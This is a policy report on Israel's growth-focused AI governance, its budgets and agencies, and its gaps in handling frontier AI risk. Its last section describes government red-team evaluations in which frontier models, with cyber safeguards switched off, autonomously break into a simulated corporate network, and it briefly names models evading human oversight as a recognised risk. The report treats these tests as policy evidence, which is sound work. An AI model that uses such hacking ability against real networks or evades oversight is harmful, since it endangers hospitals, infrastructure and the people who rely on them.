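# Israel's growth-focused AI policy and its approach to frontier AI risk

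## Who makes AI policy in Israel?

Israel has a small population, a large technology industry and no single ministry or regulator in charge of artificial intelligence (AI). Several public bodies share the work, and most exist to fund research, build infrastructure or help companies grow. Their work includes frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier AI risk is the chance of severe harm from these models. A model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or people might lose control of it.

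Israel builds few frontier models, and the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds high-tech research and development, does not expect that to change. Its draft strategy, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), says that the United States will continue to lead in large models and that Israel should not try to imitate the great powers. Israeli startups that developed their own models, such as AI21, have struggled, closed or found a buyer, according to *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, an August 2026 report in the Israeli business daily Globes.

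Israel is still exposed to the risk. An attacker can use a model built in California to attack an Israeli hospital, and Israeli officials have little say over how the developer trained it. Israeli institutions will also come to rely on such models. In a November 2026 speech, Erez Askal, the head of the government's new AI office, said that AI would soon run electricity, water and healthcare, and that a state which left this to foreign companies could lose control of basic services in a crisis (*Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, The Jerusalem Post). Askal mostly worries about depending on a supplier who might cut off access. Frontier risk is a separate problem, since a model that Israel owned could still do severe harm. To address either problem, the government needs people who know what the strongest models can do.

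### The Innovation Authority and the ministries

The Innovation Authority replaced the Office of the Chief Scientist, a unit of the economy ministry, after the Knesset (Israel's parliament) amended its law on industrial research and development in 2015. The law lets the Authority share the cost of companies' research, often through grants that companies repay through royalties if their products sell. The Authority can attach conditions to that money, including limits on moving know-how abroad. It does not license AI products, and a company that takes no grant has little reason to deal with it.

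*The first economic test of the emerging Gadi Eisenkot government*, an opinion column in The Jerusalem Post, puts the Authority's budget at about NIS 3.2 billion (new Israeli shekels), of which roughly NIS 1 billion comes through an emergency track. The column describes the Authority's job as finding market failures and investing in young companies that private investors are afraid to fund. The Authority also works to remove regulatory barriers, bring Israeli experts home and sign research agreements with other countries. According to the column, each NIS 1 million of the Authority's direct investment draws another NIS 1.28 million from private investors on average, but the column argues against budget cuts, so this estimate may be favorable to the Authority.

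The state keeps such an agency because the high-tech industry is so large. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's 2026 figures, high-tech accounts for roughly 17% of Israel's GDP, more than half of its exports and about 11% of its jobs. The Authority treats AI as an industrial question, in keeping with the mandate the Knesset gave it.

In Resolution 212 of August 2021, the Israeli government put the Minister of Innovation, Science and Technology in charge of AI policy on regulation, data, ethics, civilian cooperation with other countries and the use of AI in civilian public services. The government asked for a national plan that took account of accepted principles such as those of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. It told the Innovation Ministry to chair a team from the Prime Minister's Office, the defense and finance ministries, the Innovation Authority and other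 bodies, and gave the team 180 days to make recommendations.

The same resolution preserved the independence of the Innovation Authority and the powers of the Defense Ministry. The innovation minister therefore leads on AI rules without gaining control over the Authority's grants. The Defense Ministry's powers leave a large gap in the public record. The government's main civilian AI plan, the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), excludes defense preparations and leaves them to the bodies responsible, so it would not cover any military work on frontier models.

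The Justice Ministry has a narrower role. It jointly published Israel's 2023 policy on AI regulation and ethics with the Innovation Ministry, and it takes part in the civilian program along with the Foreign Ministry and the National Digital Agency.

Much of the money has passed through the Telem Forum, a voluntary group of public bodies that pool funds for research infrastructure. Its members are the Innovation Ministry, the Finance Ministry, the Defense Ministry's research directorate, the Innovation Authority and the committee that plans and budgets higher education. In 2021 the government assigned each part of the AI program to one or more members to lead, according to their expertise, and the Innovation Ministry led the work on regulation.

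### Large plans, smaller budgets

Governments under Benjamin Netanyahu commissioned ambitious AI plans well before ChatGPT appeared. In 2018 Netanyahu asked Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, who had earlier drawn up Israel's cybersecurity plan, to draw up one for AI. They recommended spending NIS 10 billion. According to Globes, their national initiative was ready in 2019, but repeated elections delayed its submission until 2020, and it then failed because of the political turmoil.

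In late 2020, Telem brought in Orna Berry, a former chief scientist and former Google Israel executive, to prepare another plan. She recommended spending NIS 5 billion, but the government adopted only a few of her recommendations and spent about a fifth of that amount.

The government launched the National AI Program in 2021 and funded it in two phases. Resolution 212 set aside about NIS 550 million for 2021 to 2023. The government listed as priorities research talent, a national supercomputing center, Hebrew and Arabic language processing, and a regulatory environment that lets the field develop. In February 2023 the next government passed Resolution 173, on technological leadership. Together, the two resolutions also provided for work on regulation, ethics, international forums and AI in public services.

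The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced the second phase on behalf of the partners on September 17, 2024, with NIS 500 million to last until 2027. The partners planned a national AI research institute, a specialist training program in the army, access to government data for researchers and companies, and grants for risky high-tech ventures. They also promised a center to advise ministries and local authorities on AI policy. The phases total roughly NIS 1 billion, the figure officials usually give for the whole program.

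How much that money achieved is disputed. Globes counted four national plans in seven years "with no results to date", but its own reporting suggests that this is too harsh. The Innovation Authority did sponsor a national supercomputer, for NIS 160 million, though the newspaper judged it inadequate for industry and universities. (It gives the machine's size as about 1,000 processors in one sentence and 4,000 in another.) Officials also put millions of shekels into a project to build a Hebrew language model, but shelved it when ChatGPT came out in 2022.

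The Israel Innovation Authority instead cites the Tortoise index, which ranks countries on their AI capabilities. Israel rose from 47th place in 2023 to 14th in 2025 on the index's government strategy component. Its overall rank, however, fell from fifth in 2021 to ninth in 2024 before recovering to seventh.

### The Nagel proposal and the National AI Directorate

In 2025, control of AI policy shifted toward the Prime Minister's Office. Globes reported that Netanyahu and officials in the Finance Ministry's accounting branch had fallen out with Telem and decided to found a separate National AI Directorate. Jacob Nagel, a reserve brigadier general and professor, led the committee that prepared the directorate's master plan.

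Nagel's committee proposed spending about NIS 25 billion over five years, roughly 25 times what the National AI Program had received. Most of it, NIS 18 billion, would have bought a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips within two years, for academic researchers and startups. Another NIS 2 billion would have gone to bringing scientists back to Israel and developing AI researchers, and NIS 1 billion to training in high schools and the army. Nagel also wanted a Hebrew language model.

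The government adopted the idea of a directorate but did not commit to the full sum. On October 12, 2025, Netanyahu appointed Askal to run it. Askal had commanded Unit 9900, the army's visual and geospatial intelligence unit. According to The Jerusalem Post, the directorate had 20 posts and a starting budget of NIS 120 million, mostly for 2026, with NIS 13 million a year planned from 2027 for salaries and running costs. The older program's director, Ziv Katzir, and its scientific adviser, AI21 co-founder Yoav Shoham, resigned.

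In May 2026 the cabinet unanimously approved a preliminary work plan, according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*. The plan would give universities and the public sector access to 5,000 advanced processors a year from 2027 to 2032. That makes 30,000 over six years, half the number Nagel wanted within two years. On June 16 the government approved a broader plan. Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026) calls it by the same name as the 2021 program.

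By August, Globes put the Directorate's 2026 budget at NIS 3 billion. The NIS 120 million was for setting up the office, while the larger sum seems to include spending on programs such as those for processors. The Directorate presented its plan without saying how it would divide the money. Askal's staff had expected a rise to NIS 3.6 billion, but the Finance Ministry told them the increase would be only NIS 1 billion.

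The Directorate's responsibilities overlap with those of older bodies. The Innovation Authority already had a national quantum technology plan and had invited proposals for an Israeli quantum computer when the Directorate issued its own tender for one. Budget officials at the Finance Ministry complained that Telem and the Directorate were both responsible for buying chips. Many of the critics quoted by Globes are anonymous, and they spoke during an election campaign in which Netanyahu was promoting the Directorate, but it is on record that two public bodies sought the same quantum computer. Responsibility for regulation is also unclear. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Directorate expects to pursue rules for AI while avoiding what it regards as overregulation, and the innovation minister has had a similar role since 2021.

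### Who holds authority in December 2026

Netanyahu's bloc lost its majority in the election of October 27, 2026. It won 53 of the Knesset's 120 seats and the parties opposed to him won 67, but Netanyahu remains caretaker prime minister until a new government takes office, according to Xinhua's *Israel's new parliament sworn in as opposition moves to take control* (2026). On December 6, Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief who leads the Yashar party, said he had formed a government, according to ABC News' *Israeli opposition leader Eisenkot says he's formed new government* (2026).

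Eisenkot still needs the Knesset's approval. Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov’t* (2026) reported that the speaker has to schedule a sitting within seven days of notifying the Knesset, and that Eisenkot will ask for a vote of confidence there. The result is uncertain. Without the ultra-Orthodox party United Torah Judaism, he might start with a minority government of 47 members that depends on how the Arab parties vote.

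So on December 7 the formal arrangement was still the one Netanyahu's government had left. The Directorate remained in the Prime Minister's Office, and Askal was still running it on November 9, almost two weeks after the election. The plans announced that day extended well beyond the life of a caretaker government. i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026) reported that Askal set targets of 100,000 processors and an Israeli foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can build applications on), and that the Directorate launched an institute for applying AI to national problems such as healthcare and education. Askal wants the institute to take on ten problems a year for five years.

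Those plans now depend on people who did not make them, because the Directorate is an auxiliary unit of the Prime Minister's Office and a new prime minister could keep, shrink or move it. During the campaign, Netanyahu's Likud party said that the technology entrepreneur Oren Dobronsky would be responsible for AI in the next government, but that promise lapses if Eisenkot takes over.

The ministries are even less settled. The Levant Files' *Eisenkot Announces Formation of Israel’s New Government, With Knesset Vote Still Pending* (2026) gives a provisional cabinet with Oded Forer as justice minister and no innovation minister. An earlier list in i24NEWS's *Eisenkot seals 'Change Bloc' coalition pacts as emerging cabinet lineup takes shape* (2026) had no innovation minister either. Both lists were incomplete, so the omission may mean nothing. But the Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il's *Правительство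 Айзенкота намерено закрыть 7 министерств* (2026) reported that Eisenkot intends to abolish or merge seven ministries and keep 24. If the Innovation Ministry is among the seven, the cabinet will have to give another minister its responsibility for AI regulation, which rests on a government resolution and not on a law.

The Innovation Authority's legal position is more secure, because only the Knesset can amend the law behind it, but its budget and place in government are more vulnerable. The column in The Jerusalem Post says people in the industry worry that the new government will cut the authority's budget, and warns that attaching it to a political ministry could damage its reputation for professional independence.

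## What do Israel's national AI plans count as a risk?

A new government would inherit three documents on Israel's AI goals: the National AI Program of April 2025, the Innovation Authority's draft strategy of April 2026 and the government resolution of June 16, 2026. All three address risk, but they rarely address the risk that a very capable model does severe harm. The 2025 program mostly covers risks to people's rights. The draft strategy focuses on the risk that Israeli companies lose their lead, and officials defended the June resolution as a way to avoid relying on other countries' technology.

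### The 2025 program: bias, privacy and deepfakes

The Israel Innovation Authority's 2025 program is meant to make Israel a global leader in AI in order to improve living standards, national resilience and economic growth. Its five objectives cover research infrastructure, the high-tech industry, the public sector, Israel's position abroad and preparing ministries for change. The Authority lists the country's main AI challenges as shortages of researchers, computing power and accessible data, and slow adoption of AI by companies and ministries. It also lists the need for rules that encourage innovation and match those abroad, but it does not list dangerous models.

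The Authority discusses safety in the chapter on the public sector, where it warns of biased algorithms, systems that attackers can manipulate, and "black boxes" whose decisions nobody can explain. It also lists deepfakes, disinformation and fraud on a large scale, violations of privacy and intellectual property, doubt about who is liable when a system fails, and danger to users and other people affected. The list is not exhaustive and ends with "and more".

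Some of this overlaps with frontier risk. The Authority also summarizes the OECD's AI principles, under which systems should stay safe even when someone misuses them. A regulator could interpret that to cover a model that helps with a cyberattack, but under the program no public body is responsible for determining whether a model can provide such help.

For privacy risks, by contrast, the program sets out a detailed procedure. Researchers who want to use sensitive public data would work in a "virtual research room", an isolated cloud environment. Officials approve the study, anonymize the data and load it into the room. They check the results for leaks before the researchers take them out, then delete the environment. The Authority warns that even these steps cannot fully rule out someone identifying a person from the data.

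The plans do not address the most severe risks. The 82-page program contains nothing on people losing control of AI, on biological or chemical weapons, or on testing models for dangerous capabilities. It refers only once to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle a wide range of tasks much as a human does, and says that generative AI has brought it closer. The phrase "frontier AI capabilities" also appears once, where the Authority explains that a national computing facility would give more researchers and startups access to them. The program includes the AI safety institutes among the international forums in which Israel takes part, but its stated reasons for taking part are to influence global rules and keep Israeli regulation compatible with them.

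### What the indicators reward

An appendix to the program sets out how the government would measure success. These are some of its growth indicators, followed by all five under the heading "Promoting Safe AI":

| Area | Goal | Measure | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Computing power for training large models | Thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) | 2025 |
| Defense | Training AI experts | 100 a year | 2027 |
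| High-tech | More AI experts in companies | Hundreds in total | 2027 |
| International leadership | A top-ten place in various indices | The ranking itself | Ongoing |
| Promoting Safe AI | A knowledge center on regulation | An active center | 2024 |
| Promoting Safe AI | A regulators' forum and a public forum | All relevant ministries involved; four meetings a year | Ongoing |
| Promoting Safe AI | An expert advisory group | Varied, high-level members; four meetings a year | 2025 |
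| Promoting Safe AI | A policy paper on ethics and regulation | None given | 2023 |
| Promoting Safe AI | Activity in international AI forums | Presence in all leading frameworks; closer ties with three leading countries a year | 2025 |

Two of the program's five safety items were already finished when it came out in April 2025. The Innovation Ministry had published the policy paper with the Justice Ministry in December 2023 and opened the center in early 2024. The remaining three items were convening the forums, recruiting the advisers and attending international discussions.

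The government could meet all five targets without testing any models. Suppose a foreign company releases a model that might help an attacker break into hospital networks. The official could spend three months arranging a test of it without making progress on any indicator, while holding a regulators' meeting about copyright would advance one.

Several of the growth indicators are also crude. One is met by setting up a laboratory and another by building a website. The forums could add frontier models to their agenda at any time, and a center has to exist before it can do anything useful. But some of the growth indicators measure whether Israel's position has changed, by counting processors, graduates or places in a ranking, while none of the safety indicators measure whether AI in Israel has become any safer.

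Rankings also seem to affect what officials do. In its 2026 draft, the Israel Innovation Authority gives improving Israel's standing in international indices as one reason to keep the program's website up to date. A top-ten target gives officials a reason to work on whatever the indices measure.

### The 2026 draft strategy: losing the lead

The Authority put the draft strategy out for comment from industry. In the first paragraph, it writes that AI gives Israeli high-tech a chance to strengthen its position in the world, but that this position could erode without a new strategy. One threat is competition from the United States and China, which have far more capital, data and infrastructure. Another is advanced AI itself, which the Authority takes seriously at least as a danger to software companies. Many of Israel's strongest companies sell business software by subscription, and AI agents,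 programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could soon do similar work at almost no extra cost.

In response, the draft proposes that Israel compete where "excellence outweighs scale". It sets 17 detailed five-year targets, including at least ten new companies built around AI that reach a value of $1 billion or annual recurring revenue of $100 million, ten startups in AI chip design, and 15 infrastructure companies with annual revenues of at least $50 million. The target closest to safety is for Israel to take an active part in developing international standards for AI governance.

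AGI gets more attention here than in the 2025 program. The Authority describes AGI and superintelligence as systems that can reason, plan and act on their own at or beyond human level. It concludes that Israel lacks the computing power, money and companies to compete in developing them, and that any breakthrough will come from Silicon Valley or China. It says Israeli companies should then turn that breakthrough into products.

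The Authority wants Israel to invest in "Physical AI", systems such as robots and autonomous vehicles that sense and act in the physical world. It calls this an asymmetric bet that pays off in any plausible future. If AGI arrives soon, it will need sensors, chips and machines to act through. If AGI is delayed, more of the value in AI will come from physical systems anyway. The Authority does not consider a future in which AGI arrives and does serious damage.

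The rest of the draft takes the same commercial view. The Authority describes the ideal new company as one whose software behaves in ways its developers have not fully defined in advance and, in its most advanced form, plans and acts with minimal human intervention. Much the same properties concern researchers who worry about losing control of AI. The Authority also notes that the performance gap between leading commercial models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year, and it sees this as an opening for small countries. The smaller gap also means that more people can run a capable model without its developer's safeguards.

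The draft does include some work on safety. The Authority recommends certifying the safety of robots, drones and vehicles that operate alongside people, because Israel's ambitions in Physical AI will otherwise be limited. It wants Israelis to contribute to technical standards on AI safety, and it reports that the National AI Program set up TRUST.AI, a consortium of companies and research groups working on model reliability. It also lists "safety research" among the frontier work that multinational companies could do in Israel.

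Like the 2025 program, the draft contains nothing on people losing control of AI, biological or chemical weapons, or testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It does propose making Israel a "global validation hub", but as a place for startups to show that their products work, get a regulator's approval and find their first customer. The Authority also wants to attract OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that Safe Superintelligence, a frontier company led by Ilya Sutskever, already operates in Israel. It expects such companies to bring experience for local talent, new startups and international prestige, but does not suggest asking them to let Israeli officials test their models.

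The draft's omission of weapons is weak evidence about the government as a whole. The draft is an industrial strategy from an agency whose legal purpose is to support industry, and few countries would put their biosecurity policy in such a document. The omission in the 2025 program matters more, because that program involved several ministries and has a section on safe AI.

### The June 2026 resolution and the fear of dependence

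The cabinet passed the June resolution on a proposal that the National AI Directorate prepared and Netanyahu submitted. According to Israel National News, the resolution aims to make Israel one of the world's leading AI countries, strengthen its technological independence and resilience, speed up growth and spread AI through the economy. Its eight main provisions cover computing infrastructure, a quantum computer, international alliances, training, labor market changes, a national institute with "acceleration hubs", Cyber AI and Physical AI, and better public services. The main numerical target is 100,000 processors.

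The only explicit threat in the outlet's summary is deepfakes, which appear under the provision on Cyber AI and Physical AI. The summary contains nothing on AGI, loss of control, biological or chemical weapons, or model testing, though the full resolution may go further. The cyber work could also help with one part of frontier risk, since better defenses would protect a hospital whether or not the attacker used AI. In June, The Jerusalem Post described hopes that cybersecurity and AI would strengthen each other, and cited Askal's acquaintance with a colleague named Karadi, dating from their years in Israeli intelligence, as an advantage.

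In public, officials have mainly presented the plans as a way to compete in technology. The Prime Minister's Office described the preliminary plan in May as a way to ensure technological superiority, according to JNS. Benson reported in *Israel Approves National AI Plan to Strengthen Technological Self-Reliance* (2026) that the June plan was meant to reinforce Israel's place in global technological competition. When Netanyahu launched the program in August, he said its two main objectives were to make Israel an AI superpower and to bring prosperity to its economy and public, according to Israel National News.

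Askal stresses the risk of dependence on foreign AI. In June he said that some countries would soon lead in AI while others would have to rely on technology, infrastructure and capabilities developed elsewhere. He went further in his November warning about foreign companies running basic services. The Directorate has asked for proposals for an Israeli language model. According to Globes, it wants to be ready in case a political decision abroad cuts Israeli institutions off from the models of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

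This is a reasonable fear. The Israel Innovation Authority's draft strategy notes that Microsoft has already used its terms of service to restrict some defense-related uses of its products. It also mentions that undersea communications cables are vulnerable during a war and that future foreign rules may impose new conditions.

But the Authority draws a more modest conclusion than Askal does. It thinks Israel's close ties with the United States and its membership of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, have greatly reduced the risk of losing access to computing power. It favors "managed interdependence", in which Israel keeps a small core of its own computing for defense and secret work, subsidizes access to private data centers in Israel, and relies on its allies for the rest.

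Full independence is probably out of reach. The Directorate's 100,000 processors would come from the American company Nvidia. Globes put their cost at $13.5 billion and reported that the government was planning to build its supercomputer abroad because construction would be faster there.

Dependence and frontier risk require different responses. The government should build faster and use more Israeli technology if the danger is that a supplier cuts Israel off, but a model's dangerous capabilities have to be tested for no matter who built it. The two efforts could share staff and equipment, since engineers who can train a large model are also well placed to look for its dangerous capabilities. The published plans do not make that connection.

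### Other explanations for the gap

Israel's focus on growth may be only part of the reason its AI plans neglect frontier risk. The plans do tend to address a risk in detail when it affects industry. The draft strategy, for example, covers competition, access to chips and the certification of robots at length. But the 2025 program also gives a lot of space to privacy and bias, even though addressing them can burden companies. The program's list of harms looks a lot like the OECD principles, first published in 2019, before ChatGPT. Its planners may simply have worked from an established list that included little about frontier models.

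Divided authority is another possible reason the published plans contain no promise to test frontier models. The State Comptroller of Israel, who audits the government, found that the innovation minister launched a "National Program for Artificial Intelligence" in July 2022, while the Telem Forum was already carrying out its own program. The 2025 program later gave computing to Telem and safe AI to the Innovation and Justice ministries, and left defense out. This arrangement can easily leave no one responsible for severe harm from a general-purpose model. Yet the same divisions held back projects meant to help industry, and the plans still included those projects. If poor coordination were the main cause, one would expect the plans to include a promise to test frontier models that no one had kept.

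War and political instability have taken up much of the government's attention. The Israel Innovation Authority writes that the pandemic, political turmoil, a worldwide fall in venture capital and the war that began in October 2023 made normal business extremely difficult. Officials facing such crises may well put off a danger that looks distant. But they still wrote long plans for industry, and investment in startups recovered to about $15.6 billion in 2025, 68% more than in 2023. The crises help explain delays and low ambition better than they explain which subjects the planners left out.

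A shortage of skilled staff is a stronger explanation. The Directorate started with 20 posts. In the 2025 program, the Israel Innovation Authority says that the Knowledge Center, the Innovation Ministry's center for advising regulators, needs more experts, and that ministries struggle to compete with private employers for AI specialists. Companies are also short of about 2,400 AI specialists, according to a survey by the Authority and the Samuel Neaman Institute. A team that tests frontier models would have to recruit from the same small pool. This could explain why Israel has no large testing body, but not why the government planned to train 100 AI experts a year for the army and did not plan even a small testing team.

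Israeli officials do plan ahead for computing power, though they often fail to fund or finish what they propose. Israel has had plenty of AI plans since 2019, and the government's plan for processors runs to 2032. Some critics would point to a habit of avoiding long-term planning, and the government does have a record of missed deadlines. When it decided to set up the Directorate, it promised to approve a multi-year plan within 120 days, according to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government*. Even counting from Askal's appointment in October 2025, that period ended in February 2026, four months before the cabinet approved the broader plan. A senior public-sector source told Globes that cautious budgeting and coalition politics had produced a collection of unrelated projects.

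The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a military or intelligence body could be secretly testing whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The civilian plans do not rule this out. But such work would be of limited use to a hospital or an electricity company unless the results reached the civilian officials who advise them. Secrecy also has not stopped the Authority from promoting Israel's autonomous drones and submarines in an industrial strategy, and confirming that some public body tests frontier models would reveal much less.

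## Who in Israel could test frontier AI models?

Israel's published plans do not make any public body responsible for testing frontier AI models. Several public bodies could do part of the work, and the country has people with the right skills. British officials have tested these models since 2023.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom founded one of the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of advanced AI's risks. In about two years, its staff studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology.

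Testers first need access to a model. From November 10 to 13, 2026, the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Ordinary customers can't use that version. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do for an attacker who got around the safeguards.

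The staff also need something to test the model on. They spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The staff had planted a weak point for models to find in earlier simulations, but they planted none in Zero Energy and followed many of the usual good practices for defending a network.

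GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Because the AI Security Institute tests one model after another, it can see how fast they are improving. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulation, an attack on a small and weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. Eight months later, both of OpenAI's newest models got through the institute's hardest network.

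The institute then reports to the government and the developer. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating it uses for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The institute said its results supported the rating, which gave other governments evidence from outside the company. The National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

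Finally, the institute publishes its results. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came out on December 1 with a technical report, so outsiders could see the limits of the test. No security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. The safeguards were also off, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could do with the public version.

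The institute does not license models, so its findings protect people only if someone else acts on them. Australia, which also builds few frontier models, planned its own institute with this in mind. The government announced it on November 25, 2025 (ATSE, *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity*, 2025). In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the responsible ministers, Ayres and Charlton, said it would assess new AI capabilities, publish research and work with similar institutes abroad. They also want it to work directly with Australian regulators and advise where laws need updating.

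Germany is following the British model more closely. Its National Security Council has decided to set up an institute to assess how advanced models affect German cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

### Israel's place among the institutes

At the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Israel signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In May 2024 it joined the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement, which covers models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The Israeli government's 2025 program leaves out these risks.

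A smaller group at Seoul agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. The Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists the group's members as the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union. Israel was not in that group or among the network's initial members when it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is unclear whether Israel has joined since.

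That makes it unclear what the Israel Innovation Authority meant when it said in the 2025 program that Israel takes part in "the AI Safety Institutes". Israel could be attending the network's meetings or working with a single institute, such as the British one, and it could do either without an institute of its own. Such contacts would help Israeli officials learn testing methods but would not necessarily give them access to unreleased models.

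Amit Ashkenazi contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report on behalf of a law and technology center at Tel Aviv University, according to the Shamgar Center's *The 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026).

As of December 6, 2026, Israel had no publicly known AI safety institute. The Hebrew and English press gave no clear sign that officials had proposed one or decided against it, though an unpublished ministry paper could contain a proposal.

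### The nearest Israeli bodies

On paper, the Innovation Ministry's Knowledge Center, which the Justice Ministry advises, is the government's main source of advice on AI regulation. Under the 2025 program, it helps each regulator decide whether its field needs AI rules and tries to stop regulators from contradicting one another. It also leads Israel's part in international talks on rules and standards, and develops tools for using AI responsibly.

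A health regulator could ask the center what a new British test result means for hospitals. But the center's duties do not include testing models, and the program gives it no laboratory or power to demand access from a developer. Its work plan also depends on the needs that ministries and regulators raise. A general-purpose model does not belong to any one field, so each regulator could reasonably assume that another would raise it.

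The National Cyber Directorate, the government's civilian cyber defense agency, is better placed to deal with hacking. It is separate from the National AI Directorate, though both are in the Prime Minister's Office. It warns organizations about threats, helps them respond to attacks and guides the operators of critical infrastructure. Its experts could probably test a model's hacking ability if they had a suitable simulated network and access to the model.

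In the 2025 program, however, the agency has only a minor role. Its representatives join discussions about government AI projects when needed and sit on a committee that meets quarterly to coordinate Israel's positions in international AI forums. There is no public information on whether it tests frontier models. Even if it does, its expertise would not cover testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

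The national AI research institute that the Israel Innovation Authority announced in 2024 could fill some of these gaps. In the 2025 program, the Authority describes the institute as an independent body with its own board and building. It would attract leading researchers and mainly produce academic papers. The government would pay 10% to 20% of the budget and donors the rest.

Such researchers could develop better ways of testing models. But the planners wanted any work with defense bodies to stay unclassified, partly to avoid controversy abroad. That would make it hard to test whether a model can help build a weapon, because a government might need to keep the results secret.

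The June 2026 plan called for a National Institute for Artificial Intelligence to connect government, academia, industry and investors, according to JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse*. The National Institute for Impact Oriented AI, which the National AI Directorate launched in November, is a different kind of institute. It is unclear whether the research institute is still planned.

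The Directorate's new institute's job is to get AI into everyday use. According to i24NEWS, it plans 10 to 14 projects a year and aims to implement five of the first ten within a year. Examples include projects on fourth-grade math, traffic jams on Highway 6 and a patient's first meeting with a doctor. In August, Globes reported that Orit Korman Negri, a former head of planning in the army's computing directorate, would run the institute with a budget in the tens of millions of shekels.

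That money could pay for a small testing team, but managers who must deliver five projects in a year have little reason to spend five months building a simulated network. In his launch speech, Askal called for trustworthy AI and better protection of AI systems. He also wants flexible regulation, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В Израиле создан Национальный институт искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The directorate could build on those aims later, but testing frontier models was not among the institute's announced tasks.

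Some of the best testers work for private companies. Irregular, a security firm with Israeli founders, tests advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *הסיוט הגדול של עידן ה-AI מתחיל להתממש* (שחף, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's tests of that model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the tasks rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

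The Israeli government could hire such a firm much faster than it could build a team, but the firm would be less independent. A company that relies on developers for early access has a reason not to upset them, and without a government contract it has no duty to tell Israeli officials what it finds.

### Dependence on foreign models

Israelis use foreign models heavily. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Israelis used its Claude models about seven times as much as expected for the country's working-age population, the highest ratio of any country.

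The government is also making it easier for its staff to use such tools. In the 2025 program, the Israel Innovation Authority describes plans for ministries to share AI components through Nimbus, the government cloud that Google and Amazon supply. Officials would buy ready-made AI tools centrally and adapt generative models to ministries' internal information. A flaw in one widely used model could therefore affect many public services.

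A few frontier developers have had staff in Israel. Safe Superintelligence has offices in Tel Aviv and California. AI21's position is less clear because Globes did not specify what had become of it. The newspaper also reported in August that Anthropic was about to buy Decart, another Israeli AI company. The sale would give Anthropic, one of the leading frontier developers, an Israeli team.

Having these companies nearby might help officials find the right person to contact, but it does not give them a right to test the companies' models, because Israel's policy does not require developers to share their models with the state.

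### A worked case: a foreign model that can hack

If an American company were about to release a model that could break into well-defended networks, Israeli officials would probably first learn of it from the company. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level. Days later, it offered vetted cyber defenders a less restricted version of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). An Israeli bank or security company that joined such a program could prepare early. Public sources do not show whether any Israeli government body has joined.

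The US government might know more, but it may not share it. The American framework for testing advanced AI is voluntary, secret, and closed to everyone outside the process, including allied states, according to *המסגרת של ממשל טראמפ לבדיקת יכולות AI מתקדמות* (קצבורג, 2026). Israeli intelligence agencies might still hear about the model privately from their American counterparts, but no public evidence shows that they would, or that they would pass the warning on to a hospital.

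The British institute could provide an independent result, though perhaps only after a model is released. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the institute published its findings. During those weeks, anyone without private access to them had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own rating.

If Israeli officials then want their own test, the computing would be cheap. At the median cost of the British runs, twelve attempts would cost about $2,000. The hard parts are building a realistic network, finding people who can interpret the results and getting a version of the model without safeguards. The National Cyber Directorate or a military unit may have the network and the people. Either could test the public version once it is on sale, but if the model refused to attack, the testers would not know whether it was incapable or its safeguards had stopped it.

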